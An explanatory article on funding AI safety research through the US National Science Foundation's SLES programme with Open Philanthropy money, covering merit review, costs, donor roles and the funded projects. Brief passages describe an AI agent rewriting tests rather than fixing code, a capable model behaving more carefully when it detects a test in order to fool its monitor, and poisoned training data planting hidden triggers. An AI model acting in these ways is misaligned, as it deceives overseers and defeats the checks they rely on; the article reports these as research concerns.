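# Funding AI safety research through government science agencies with philanthropic money

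## What does it mean to fund AI safety through a government research agency?

A donor who wants more research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can make a direct grant to a researcher or university it has selected, or can give the money to a government science agency. In the second option, the agency route, the agency runs a competition and its staff choose the projects with advice from outside academics. The main American example of this route in AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a $20 million programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 2023 with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, for NSF to pass on to research projects.

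AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that nobody intended. Systems can cause such harm by breaking down or by pursuing the wrong goal effectively. NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers must prevent. For instance, an AI agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the software. A programmer who checks only the test results will not notice that the software is still broken.

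### The agency and the donors

NSF is one of the main public funders of basic science in the United States, and most of its grants go to universities. It dates from 1950 and its core mission is foundational research, according to *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a letter from the official then performing the duties of NSF's director. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese report of figures from the journal *Nature*, NSF has a budget of $8.8 billion and was on course in August 2026 to make about 6,100 new awards that fiscal year. A gift of $5 million is less than a thousandth of that budget, too little to change NSF as a whole, but it can contribute substantially to creating one programme.

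Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a group that looks for highly effective charities, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It works out where philanthropic money might do the most good and recommends grants, which is why its announcements say that it "recommended" a sum. For most of its history, it mainly advised Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its growing work for other large donors, and reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). SLES predates the change, so its papers use the old name.

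### How a proposal becomes a grant

Suppose a computer scientist at a state university wants to build a monitor that catches AI agents tampering with tests. To get NSF money, the scientist usually starts from a solicitation, a public call for proposals that states the topic, the funding available, who may apply and the deadline. If outside donors share the cost with the agency, the solicitation is called co-funded. NSF now gives applicants at least 90 days from the announcement to apply.

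The scientist writes the proposal, but the university submits it. If the proposal succeeds, the university receives the money and is responsible for how it is spent. At NSF, staff first check that the proposal follows the rules, and NSF can return it without review if it lacks a required section.

A programme officer, an NSF employee who is a scientist, engineer or educator, then takes charge of each proposal and picks its reviewers. Under NSF's procedure for SLES, usually three to ten experts from outside the agency read each proposal. Applicants may suggest reviewers to use or avoid, but the officer can ignore the suggestions. Some reviewers send in written opinions individually, which NSF calls "ad hoc" review. Others meet as a panel to discuss a batch of proposals and agree on a short summary of each. NSF calls the whole process merit review.

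Reviewers only advise. The programme officer reads their reviews and recommends an award or a rejection. NSF tells applicants that straight "excellent" ratings don't guarantee an award, and that a proposal can win without them. The officer also considers the set of projects as a whole, such as whether it covers different approaches to the same question, includes a risky project that could prove valuable, or helps build research capacity in a new area. How a donor's money is spent therefore depends heavily on who the programme officer is, which reviewers that person knows to ask, and what that person thinks the programme is for.

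The recommendation goes to a division director, who heads the part of NSF that runs the programme and accepts or refuses it. NSF aims to make this decision within six months of the deadline. If the director accepts, a grants officer in a separate office checks the business, financial and policy aspects and issues the award. This stage generally takes about 30 days for universities, though NSF warns that it can take longer when a private funder is involved. Only the grants officer can commit NSF's money, so a university that hires someone because of an encouraging call from the programme officer does so at its own risk.

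NSF rejects most proposals. By its figures, researchers submit 2.3 proposals on average for every award they receive. Rejected applicants get an explanation and the full reviews, without the reviewers' names, and may resubmit after substantially revising the proposal.

### The two criteria

NSF reviewers judge proposals on every subject by two criteria. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts is the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific outcomes that society wants. NSF expects a proposal to satisfy both. For each criterion, reviewers consider how much the project could achieve, how original it is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, whether the team is qualified, and whether it has the resources it needs.

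Broader impacts, the less obvious criterion, can come from the research itself or from activities around it. NSF's 2023 examples ranged from better science teaching and wider participation in science to national security and economic competitiveness. Our computer scientist could argue that the monitor will protect people who rely on AI-written software. A summer course for schoolteachers would also count. Neither criterion measures how much a project would reduce the danger from AI, which is presumably what the donor cares about most. A solicitation can partly address this by adding its own criteria, as the SLES solicitation did. The two general criteria still apply, and they seem likely to stay because the National Science Board (2026), NSF's governing body, reviewed them and found both appropriate to the agency's mission.

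Other parts of the process have changed since 2023. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a full proposal now needs only two reviewers, one of whom may be a member of NSF's staff. A memo to staff a week earlier, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), announced that programme officers would be able to recommend an award without any panel discussion, and told them to keep most panel summaries to five sentences. It attributed the changes to a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown and to having fewer staff to clear it. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, put staffing at 65 per cent of its level in February 2025. An officer can still ask for five outside reviews, but a donor who joined an NSF competition today could count on less outside review than Open Philanthropy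 could in 2023. The computing directorate has also replaced its divisions with broader sections, according to NSF (2026), so the official who approves an award there may no longer have the title of division director. NSF has dropped for now a plan that would have made grants easier to cancel, as Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*.

### Four ways to work with an agency, or around it

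Donors co-operate most fully with an agency when they contribute money to its competition, as the SLES donors did. The agency manages the review and makes the awards. The SLES donors were observers who could see proposals and reviews but had no vote.

A donor can also make its own grants alongside the agency's. The donor and the agency agree on a theme and may share notes, but each pays for the projects it prefers. This lets the donor decide what it funds and spares both sides the legal work of moving private money into a government account. But the donor has to find and judge its own applicants, and its grantees cannot say that they won an NSF award.

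The donor can instead wait until the agency has made its awards, then fund good proposals that it rejected. There were 2.3 proposals for every award, so there should be plenty of these, already written and reviewed. The donor may not need the agency's help, because NSF sends applicants their reviews and applicants can forward them. A donor might look for projects that split the reviewers, or that scored badly on broader impacts and well on everything else. But this approach will miss the best ideas about AI safety if the people who have them never applied to NSF.

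Finally, the donor can bypass the agency and make direct grants. It can write its own call for proposals or approach researchers it admires, and it can use specialist review, in which people who work on AI safety choose what to fund. It can also fund people whom an agency programme excludes. SLES accepted proposals only from American universities and non-profit organisations, so independent researchers and laboratories abroad could not apply.

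A donor can do several of these at once. A foundation might contribute to an agency's competition, fund a few of the rejected proposals itself, and make direct grants for work that no agency would support.

### Where a dollar goes

On the agency route, a foundation gives money to NSF, which spends it alongside money from Congress on the winning projects. A donation can't obviously be matched to any one project. NSF gave SLES researchers a sample acknowledgement for their papers, which credits NSF for the grant and says the donors' funds supported it "in part". NSF makes the award to the university, where the money is split.

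One part pays the direct costs, which are the things the project itself uses, such as a doctoral student's stipend, computing time and travel. The other part pays indirect costs: the buildings, electricity, libraries, accountants and compliance staff that the project needs but that nobody can sensibly bill to it alone. American research universities usually negotiate an indirect-cost rate with the federal government and add that percentage to the direct costs of each federal grant. SLES set no special limit on it. If the rate is *r* and the whole grant is *G*, the amount left for the research is *G* / (1 + *r*). Take a rate of 50 per cent, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple. Out of each dollar, about 67 cents reaches the project and 33 cents goes to the university's general costs. (The real formula exempts some items, including large equipment and tuition, so the university's share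 is usually somewhat smaller than this.)

With a direct grant, the foundation pays the university itself. The university still divides the money between the project and indirect costs, but the donor can set its own terms. If the donor agreed to pay indirect costs of only 10 per cent, about 91 cents of each dollar would reach the project. On a grant of $800,000, the ceiling for the smaller of the two kinds of SLES project, the researcher would have roughly $727,000 to spend instead of $533,000.

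That comparison makes the direct grant look slightly better than it is. The university has to pay for overhead such as heating whoever funds the research, and if the donor covers less of it, the university must find the rest elsewhere or turn the grant down. A donor making direct grants also has to employ people to find applicants, read proposals and check on progress, which NSF's staff and reviewers do on the agency route. A foundation with a strong AI safety team can do this cheaply, but a donor that has never made a research grant can't, and access to NSF's staff and reviewers may be worth more to it than the cents lost on each dollar.

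The larger claims for and against funding through an agency are harder to express in money. Supporters hope for expert judgement, access to university departments that a foundation does not reach, and the prestige of an NSF award. Critics expect delay and timid choices. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, gives some support to each side, describing a lean and highly professional agency that nevertheless favours overly conservative research and burdens scientists with bureaucracy. A donor would want to know whether reviewers from the wider discipline pick out good safety research or mostly work that looks familiar to them. It also matters whether NSF's name brings new people into the field or encourages researchers to redescribe their existing work to fit the call, and whether a donated dollar draws public money towards AI safety or pays for something the agency would have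 funded anyway. The donor would also want to know how many months the money takes to arrive, how much say over topics they give up, and whether the programme would survive a change of government.

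## How did NSF and Open Philanthropy divide the work?

Most of the terms on which NSF and the two donors shared SLES are in the solicitation NSF posted on 27 February 2023, which has the logos of all three organisations at the top.

### How the programme came about

The person who announced the call to AI safety researchers wrote that it followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. If a year is about right, the talks began in early 2022, well before ChatGPT made AI safety a mainstream subject.

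The Center for AI Safety (2023), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, wrote in its year-in-review newsletter that it had "helped initiate and advise" the fund. This is the best clue to who negotiated, and it suggests that the push for SLES came at least partly from a third party. However, the Center was not independent of the donors. Open Philanthropy recommended a $4,025,729 general support grant to it in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023), and had already supported it in November 2022, when the talks were presumably under way.

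That was not improper. Someone had to explain to NSF what AI safety researchers wanted to study, and a group that the donor already knew and funded was a natural choice. But it means that the account of how SLES began comes from people who wanted it to exist. The Center claimed only to have helped, even in a newsletter that ends with a request for donations, where an organisation will usually claim as much credit as it reasonably can.

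Less is public about NSF's side. The solicitation lists four programme directors from three divisions of the computing directorate as contacts, but that doesn't show they did the negotiating. AI safety supporters had also organised responses to an NSF request for information, hoping to increase funding for the subject, but that campaign was apparently aimed at a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator.

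The agency and the donor described their shared programme differently. Open Philanthropy listed its grant under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions, told Federal News Network that the challenge was to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The article compares this with the safety engineering behind bridges and aeroplanes, and its main example of failure is a facial-recognition system trained on too narrow a range of faces. The solicitation is broad enough to fit both descriptions. NSF picked the reviewers, who would probably prefer different proposals depending on which description they had in mind.

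### The money

NSF planned to spend half of the $20 million in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, if the funds were available. It offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years, and Synergy grants of $800,001 to $1.5 million for up to four years. At the maximum budget and length, a Foundation project would have about $270,000 a year and a Synergy project $375,000, including the university's indirect costs.

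NSF expected to fund up to five Foundation projects and up to four Synergy projects at each of the two deadlines. If all nine received the maximum grant, a round would cost $10 million (5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million), the same as the annual budget. Smaller grants would leave room for more projects, and NSF announced 11 in the first round, totaling $10.9 million.

This was a lot of money for AI safety. By one estimate at the time, the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on it in 2020.

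Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million, or one dollar for every three of public money. This assumes that the $20 million included the gift, as NSF's description of it as the total to be invested suggests. The solicitation lists Good Ventures separately, but probably for the same gift, since Open Philanthropy generally recommended grants and Good Ventures paid for them.

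Open Philanthropy's share could also have differed from the plan. If NSF had run short of money and the programme had shrunk to $15 million, the same gift would have been a third of the total.

Total spending on safety research with the $5 million gift was $20 million, but NSF might have funded some of this research without the gift. If NSF would have spent *A* on this kind of research anyway, the gift added $20 million − *A*. It added the full $20 million only if *A* was zero.

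If NSF would otherwise have spent nothing, *A* is zero and each donated dollar produced four dollars of research. If NSF would have spent its own $15 million anyway, the gift added $5 million, or one dollar for each dollar donated, and the donor could have added as much through direct grants. If NSF would have run a $20 million programme without the gift, the gift added no safety research and only freed $5 million of NSF's money for something else.

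Nobody has published a figure for *A*, and the available evidence is mixed. The claim that Open Philanthropy's support was essential suggests that *A* was low, although it came in a message thanking the donor. But NSF could have afforded SLES alone. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports that NSF spent over $800 million on AI-related work in fiscal 2023. NSF's planned contribution to SLES was about $7.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of that.

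NSF might also have funded some of the research anyway, through other programmes. Littman's division already had one called Robust Intelligence, on the powers and limits of the core algorithms behind AI, and some of the professors who applied to SLES could presumably have applied there. So *A* was probably above zero, and the true return on a donated dollar was probably less than four dollars. It could still have been well above one dollar, because NSF might have been willing to pay for a programme on AI safety but unlikely to start one until somebody offered money and a proposal.

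### What the donors could and could not do

The division of roles was as follows.

| | NSF | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Received them and checked that they followed the rules | Their employees could not take part in any |
| Review | Picked the reviewers and ran the process | Could observe, and had access to information on proposals, panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names |
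| Awards | Made all the decisions | Had no vote |
| Progress | Received annual and final reports from grantees | Received information from those reports through NSF |
| Publications | Grantees had to acknowledge its support | Grantees had to acknowledge their support |

NSF told SLES applicants that the donors would "only observe the review process" and that NSF would make the award decisions. An SLES award is therefore no evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy thought the project worth funding. One contributor to an online discussion of AI safety projects mistakenly wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff took part in evaluating the proposals, and reasoned that they would not have chosen many projects irrelevant to the safety of highly advanced AI. A project's relevance to advanced AI has to be judged by reading about the project itself.

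The published rules don't cover informal conversation, and an observer might have told a programme officer that they disliked a proposal, though there is no sign that this happened. The donors had a much better opportunity to influence the programme earlier, when the parties were agreeing on what topics to invite proposals on.

By observing, the donors could learn which researchers wanted to work on safety, including people they had never met, and what academic reviewers thought of their ideas. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to fund good proposals that NSF rejected, it would not have had to ask the applicants to come forward. But anonymous reviews are hard to interpret. How seriously to take a complaint that a proposal lacks originality depends on whether the reviewer follows AI safety research closely or has never read any. NSF didn't specify whether observers could attend panel meetings,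 where they would at least have seen who the reviewers were.

NSF barred the donors' employees from joining a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, and from writing a letter supporting one. This makes sense because the donors could read every proposal, and so should not have a stake in any of them. The ban didn't extend to people the donors funded, so a professor with an existing Open Philanthropy grant could apply like anyone else.

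After the awards, the donors relied on NSF for information about the projects. Each grantee had to send NSF an annual report at least 90 days before the end of the budget period, and a final report within 120 days of the grant's end. NSF agreed to share information from both reports with the donors. It did not give them the power to stop a disappointing project or change its direction, a power that a foundation can reserve in the terms of a direct grant.

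NSF had kept a donor out of the selection before. In an earlier programme on fairness in AI, Amazon paid part of the cost, but NSF said the company would "not play a role in the selection of proposals". According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets NSF lists for that programme leave out Amazon's contribution, so they show only NSF's share of each project. The SLES donors instead gave their money to NSF, which passed it to the universities through its grants.

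A donor can also negotiate for more control over its half of a budget. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, agreed to pay half the cost of institutes on one theme in NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, a call for much larger projects than SLES. Applicants had to prepare two budgets, one under NSF's rules and the other under the foundation's, which included its own policy on indirect costs. This makes more work for applicants, but it lets the donor limit how much of its money goes to indirect costs. SLES applicants prepared a single budget under NSF's rules.

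The same call let applicants to another theme refuse money from particular partners by submitting a one-sentence objection. SLES had no such option, so researchers who didn't want Open Philanthropy's name on their papers had to look for funding elsewhere.

### Who could apply

American universities and two-year community colleges could apply, as could non-profit organisations, including independent laboratories, museums and professional societies. Companies could not apply, so the money could not go directly to the firms building the most capable AI systems. Their staff could still contribute, and NSF's sample list of project members includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation.

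Institutions could submit any number of proposals, but NSF limited individuals. Nobody could appear on more than one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, or hold a senior role on more than two awards over the life of the programme. If someone broke the limit, NSF would keep the proposals that arrived first and return the rest unread. With about 18 awards planned in all, these limits stopped a few well-known professors from attaching themselves to a large share of them, but also made researchers with two good ideas pick one.

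NSF also prohibited universities from promising to add their own money, so a rich university could not improve its chances by making such an offer.

### What a proposal had to contain

Applicants had 15 pages to describe the project. Besides the usual section on broader impacts, NSF required four sections with fixed headings: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. It would return a proposal without review if any was missing.

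**Components** covers the parts of the system and why they suit it. The scientist would describe the agent that writes the code and the monitor that watches it, and explain why the monitor should itself use machine learning. One reason might be that agents can tamper with tests in too many ways for a programmer to list in advance.

**Rationale** sets out in plain language what it would mean for the system to be safe, and why that matters. NSF wanted a definition of safety that applied "end to end", to the system as a whole, and was either mathematically precise or testable by experiment. A monitor that is "usually reliable" would not do. The scientist might instead promise that, of every thousand attempts to tamper with a test, no more than five would get past the monitor and reach the user. (The number is invented for illustration.)

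The Safety Plan set out the conditions under which the promise would hold and a method for checking how fully the system met it. The scientist might assume that the monitor can see every file the agent changes. If the agent can also edit files the monitor can't see, the promise no longer applies. The method had to be at least partly automated or interactive, such as a program that generates thousands of tampering attempts and counts how many the monitor misses.

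**Validation** is the plan for showing that all this works, through simulations, prototypes and integration with actual systems, which could be small. For a $1.5 million Synergy project, NSF required experiments with an actual learning-enabled system, so simulations and a proof were not enough.

NSF also used the four headings as review criteria, in addition to intellectual merit and broader impacts. Applicants had to name a safety property, and reviewers had to consider whether the project could establish it. The criteria did not cover how much harm the property would prevent, so a precise guarantee about a minor hazard could satisfy all four more easily than an exploratory study of a major one.

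The format also suits some kinds of AI better than others. An engineer working on a self-driving car can say that it must not hit pedestrians, state the weather and speeds in which this should hold, and test it on a track. It is much harder to say what conditions a chatbot will meet when millions of people use it for any purpose they like, or to reduce "safe" to one property that a program can check. An investigation of whether a model has learned goals that its developers didn't intend would be even harder to fit into the format, since researchers might not know what to measure until they were well into the work. NSF accepted evidence from experiments as well as mathematical guarantees, but researchers who relied on experiments still had to define safety for their system before they began to study it.

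## What research did the NSF programme pay for?

SLES paid for about 20 projects over two rounds. Nearly half are about physical machines, such as self-driving cars and household robots, and most of the others are about machine learning in general. Three are about generative models, which write text or make images.

### The projects

NSF named the 11 winners of the first round in 2023. They shared $10.9 million, which is exactly the total for eight Foundation grants and three Synergy grants at the maximum size, although NSF gave no breakdown.

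The second round is harder to reconstruct, because NSF doesn't seem to have announced its winners in the same way. The best guide is the agenda of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) on 26 February 2025, which doubled as a meeting of the researchers leading SLES projects. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by them. Eleven of the speakers came from first-round teams, and a twelfth, Claire Tomlin, works at Berkeley, a partner in two first-round projects. That leaves nine projects that probably won in 2024, which is also the number NSF had planned to fund. The true number could be slightly higher. Tomlin may have been presenting a separate award, and some second-round teams may not have given a talk. (Princeton's first-round team didn't.)

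Universities and researchers have reported the size of four of the nine awards. Two University of Illinois teams got $800,000 each (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*; Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*). A University of New Hampshire project got $1,499,417, according to the university's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, and Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, lists an award of $439,425. These four awards total about $3.5 million. If the other five were three more Synergy grants and two Foundation grants, each as large as NSF's plan allowed, the round cost about $9.6 million, though it probably cost somewhat less.

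The table sorts the 20 projects by the type of system they propose to make safe, based on their titles or public summaries. Projects that name robots, vehicles or power systems are in the first row, and those that name generative models are in the last. All others count as general machine learning.

| Subject | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and power systems | Princeton (cars and home robots); Virginia Tech and Berkeley (power systems); Penn (kitchen robots); Illinois and South Carolina (cars and aircraft); Virginia (self-driving cars); Nebraska and Augusta (autonomous vehicles) | Southern California (groups of robots or vehicles); New Hampshire (robots for older people at home); Purdue (self-driving cars) |
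| General machine learning | Wisconsin (unfamiliar inputs); Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State (reinforcement learning); Penn and Berkeley (unknown environments) | Cornell and Georgia Tech (monitoring and safe learning); Utah (learning from human feedback); Illinois (graph neural networks); Oregon State (human norms); Ohio State (human-AI ecosystems) |
| Generative models | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois | Illinois (language models) |
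| Total | 11 | 9 |

The share of projects on language models did not rise in the second round, even though applicants had until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Two of the 11 first-round projects were on generative models, compared with one of the nine in the second round. These numbers are too small to show a decline, and the share would have risen slightly if Ohio State's project on "human-AI ecosystems" were about chatbots.

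The rule probably understates the number of projects about machines. Penn's project with Berkeley counts as general because NSF's summary names no machine, but the project's leaders belong to Penn's robotics laboratory. Cornell and Georgia Tech's project draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and aims to help build "autonomous systems with embodied intelligence", according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Oregon State's team has apparently tested its methods on mobile robots. Including these three brings the total to 12 of the 20 projects.

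### Robots: rules, stress tests and monitors

One of the Penn projects aims to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A robot rewarded only for cooking quickly could learn to spill boiling water on the floor. The GRASP Lab's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes the team's alternative, which starts with a language for writing down the steps of a task and what the robot must avoid.

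A robot with a camera can't tell from a written rule what a spill looks like, so the team attaches pictures to the rules. The team then plans to estimate where the robot is likely to be unsure and to build a monitor that checks the robot's work as it goes. The researchers will also set up scenes designed to make the robot fail, first in simulation and then in a mock kitchen. Dinesh Jayaraman, one of the project's leaders, says part of the difficulty is knowing where a robot would fail.

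Engineers call the search for such failures falsification. Suppose a car must always stay at least a metre from the vehicle in front. The tester looks for a sequence of events, such as a pattern of braking by the vehicle in front, that makes the car break this rule. Most methods start with a guess and make small changes that bring the car closer to a violation, but this search can get stuck.

NSF lists a paper on a faster way to search for failures under award 2416459, which appears from its subject to be Oregon State's project. The researchers work out every behaviour that the rule permits and represent these as a collection of flat-sided shapes in a space with many dimensions, where each point is one complete run of the system. They then measure how far a run is from each shape, and use those distances to choose what to try next. Their algorithms were 10 to 100 times as fast as the best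 existing ones. This is a substantial gain for testing machines whose rules can be written in this form, although a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there is none.

Testing will miss some failures, so engineers also want a monitor that gives warning during use. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) describes a University of Southern California project on groups of machines that work together in settings such as warehouses and wildfire prevention. A paper that NSF lists under award 2417075, apparently the same project, describes a way to predict whether a swarm of drones is about to break a rule.

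The method uses conformal prediction, which puts a reliable margin of error around any predictor's output. The engineers run the system *n* times, record how far the prediction was off each time, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If a new run happens under the same conditions, its error will be no larger than the *k*-th smallest with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up. With 99 runs and *δ* = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is half a metre and the drones must stay at least two metres apart, a monitor that predicts a gap of 2.7 metres can report with at least 90 per cent confidence that they will.

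This guarantee fails if the real world differs from the simulator that produced the 99 runs. The researchers therefore assume a limit on the statistical distance between the two and widen the margin to allow for it. They tested the method in a drone simulator. An engineer would have to know that limit to rely on the method outdoors, and it's not obvious how they could find it out.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

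A conventional image classifier has to choose from the labels it learned in training. It gives each label a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier trained only on cars, pedestrians and billboards cannot answer "none of these". It can also give a very high probability to one of those labels when the object is unlike anything in its training data.

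*Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the danger with a frame from a video of a Tesla nearly hitting a train. A model trained on driving data labels an unknown object as a billboard with 95 per cent confidence and predicts that it is safe to drive on. Li and Zhu's project, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, develops algorithms that detect inputs outside the range of the training data, so that the system can slow down or request help.

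The usual approach is to calculate a familiarity score for each input and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. If 95 per cent of familiar objects score above it, a car that passes a thousand ordinary objects will raise 50 false alarms, and braking for each one would be dangerous. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the car would mistake more trains for billboards. Better algorithms separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects more widely, so fewer of them overlap.

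A second paper under the Southern California award studies another response to unfamiliar data, test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the examples that come with a new task. The researchers worked out mathematically, for a simplified model, when a single step of this training makes up for a mismatch between the old data and the new. They then tested the method on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and found that it needed between a third and a fifth as many examples. That makes the model easier to adapt, but a self-driving car would still have to detect that the train was unfamiliar before it could adapt to it.

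### Language models and image generators

The second-round project on language models, led by Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois, tackles false answers, harmful answers, and answers that change when a user repeats the question. Developers often measure these faults by paying people to label a model's output, but this is slow and the labellers disagree. Zhao and Zhang want measures that a computer can calculate from the output alone, and propose basing them on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

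For example, a researcher could ask a chatbot ten times whether two medicines are safe together, then ask ten more times in different words. It might say yes every time to the first wording, but only seven times to the second. Three of the ten answers would have to change for the two sets to match. If switching between yes and no counts as 1, the distance between the sets is the average change per answer, 0.3. A perfectly consistent model would score zero. For longer answers, the size of a change could depend on how much the meaning differs.

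A model can be consistent but wrong, so the project also measures two other things. The first is how the model handles rare or unfamiliar situations. The second is whether its answers serve the user's aims and avoid false or misleading claims, which the researchers hope to estimate using documents retrieved from the internet. If they find a problem in a model whose weights are public, they can retrain it. For a closed model, they plan to improve the answers through repeated prompting.

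Harvard's project sought mathematical assurances that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour. At the 2025 workshop, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard gave a talk called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets people recognise it as machine-made, so a proof that strong watermarks are impossible would give policymakers a reason not to rely on them. UCLA and Illinois proposed to check the safety of systems that generate output step by step, as chatbots do, and to make them respect constraints.

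The most detailed result on generative models comes from the Southern California award, although the award was for groups of robots and vehicles. Researchers studied a model that makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Before the model had finished the first step, they could predict the layout of the final picture surprisingly well from where these features were active. They could also rearrange the layout by altering the features in the early steps. By the middle steps the layout was fixed, but they could still change the style, and near the end they could change only small details of texture.

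This is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. It has little to do with warehouses, so a reader who judged the project by its title would have missed it. Papers often credit several grants, so SLES may have paid for only part of the work.

### What the researchers thought was missing

The 2025 workshop also produced a report on the state of the field, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur and colleagues, 2025). According to the report, most SLES researchers had a background in control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by computers) or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification. The organisers therefore also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. Most participants came from universities. IBM and the research company Galois were represented, but the participant list includes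 nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the programme's donors.

They disagreed about what "safe" means. Some called a system safe if it stays within set limits, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit. Others meant that it withstands deliberate attack. A third group focused on the people using the system, and would call a model unsafe if it gave the right answer for the wrong reasons. They all agreed that context matters. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home.

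The report describes weaknesses in the researchers' own methods. Proofs offer the strongest guarantees, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the world that may be false. Statistical methods can handle larger systems but may miss rare disasters. Testing gives no guarantee, and researchers lack good ways to tell when they have tested enough. Research on attacks has often been unrealistic. In a typical image recognition study, researchers change the pixels of a picture by less than some small amount, whereas a real car has to deal with rain and fog. Some participants worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case would make systems so cautious that they became less safe.

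For language models and agents, the participants wanted more research on poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a robot or software agent. They asked how one agent in a group might persuade others of something false, and whether models that reason at length are easier or harder to attack. They also called repeatedly for shared benchmarks. The report's summary of representative problems covers uncertainty, monitoring, interpretability and attacks, but not models that deceive their developers or pursue their own goals.

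Alur and colleagues argue that government should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. This seems too sweeping, since a company that sells self-driving cars has a commercial reason to stop them crashing. The argument is stronger for harms that fall on people other than the customer, or that may not appear for years. Alur and colleagues are also academics who depend on government grants, and they made the argument at a meeting with few people from industry to disagree.

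### Was it relevant to advanced AI?

People who follow AI safety have disagreed about whether these projects help with the systems that worry them most. Some who read the abstracts thought most of the projects were relevant to advanced AI. Others saw them as ordinary engineering safety, and Federal News Network's comparison with bridges and aeroplanes gives the same impression of the programme.

A strict test is whether a project's description concerns generative models, or systems that pursue something other than what people want. Five of the 20 projects pass. They are the three on generative models, one at Utah and one at Oregon State. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) presents the Utah project under the heading "The Alignment Problem". The project aims to estimate how badly a system might perform when it has learned its goals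 from imperfect human feedback, and to create short tests of whether those goals match a person's. Chatbot developers also train their systems on human feedback, so the project is directly connected to advanced AI. Yet Utah's award is the smallest of those whose size is known. Oregon State's talk was about aligning agents with human norms, and the papers under what is apparently its award include one on robots that cause unintended side effects when they work together.

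Five out of 20 is far from "most". Reaching "most" requires counting projects whose methods might carry over from machines to advanced AI. The main disagreement is whether they would. For example, Illinois and South Carolina's project transfers control of a car or aircraft between controllers to keep it safe, according to Illinois MechSE, the university's mechanical engineering department. In the standard version of this design, a high-performance controller drives, and a simpler one that engineers trust takes over when danger is near. AI safety researchers have proposed something similar for powerful models they don't trust, with a weaker and more trusted model checking the work.

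The analogy is useful but has two weaknesses. Danger is much harder to define for an AI agent than for an aircraft, so it is less clear when the backup should take over, and a weaker model might not be able to finish the job safely. More importantly, a sufficiently capable model might try to fool its monitor by behaving more carefully when it recognises a test, which a car doesn't do. A stress test would then no longer be good evidence of how the model behaves in use, and a margin of error calculated from past runs would be worthless.

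The sceptics therefore describe the list as a whole more accurately. They would be wrong to dismiss the programme entirely, since a quarter of the projects pass even the strict test, and the work on image generators shows that a grant for robots can support research on the inner workings of a model. Some people who worry about advanced AI also support work on proofs and precise specifications. The surveys that the workshop report recommends include *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about the technology.

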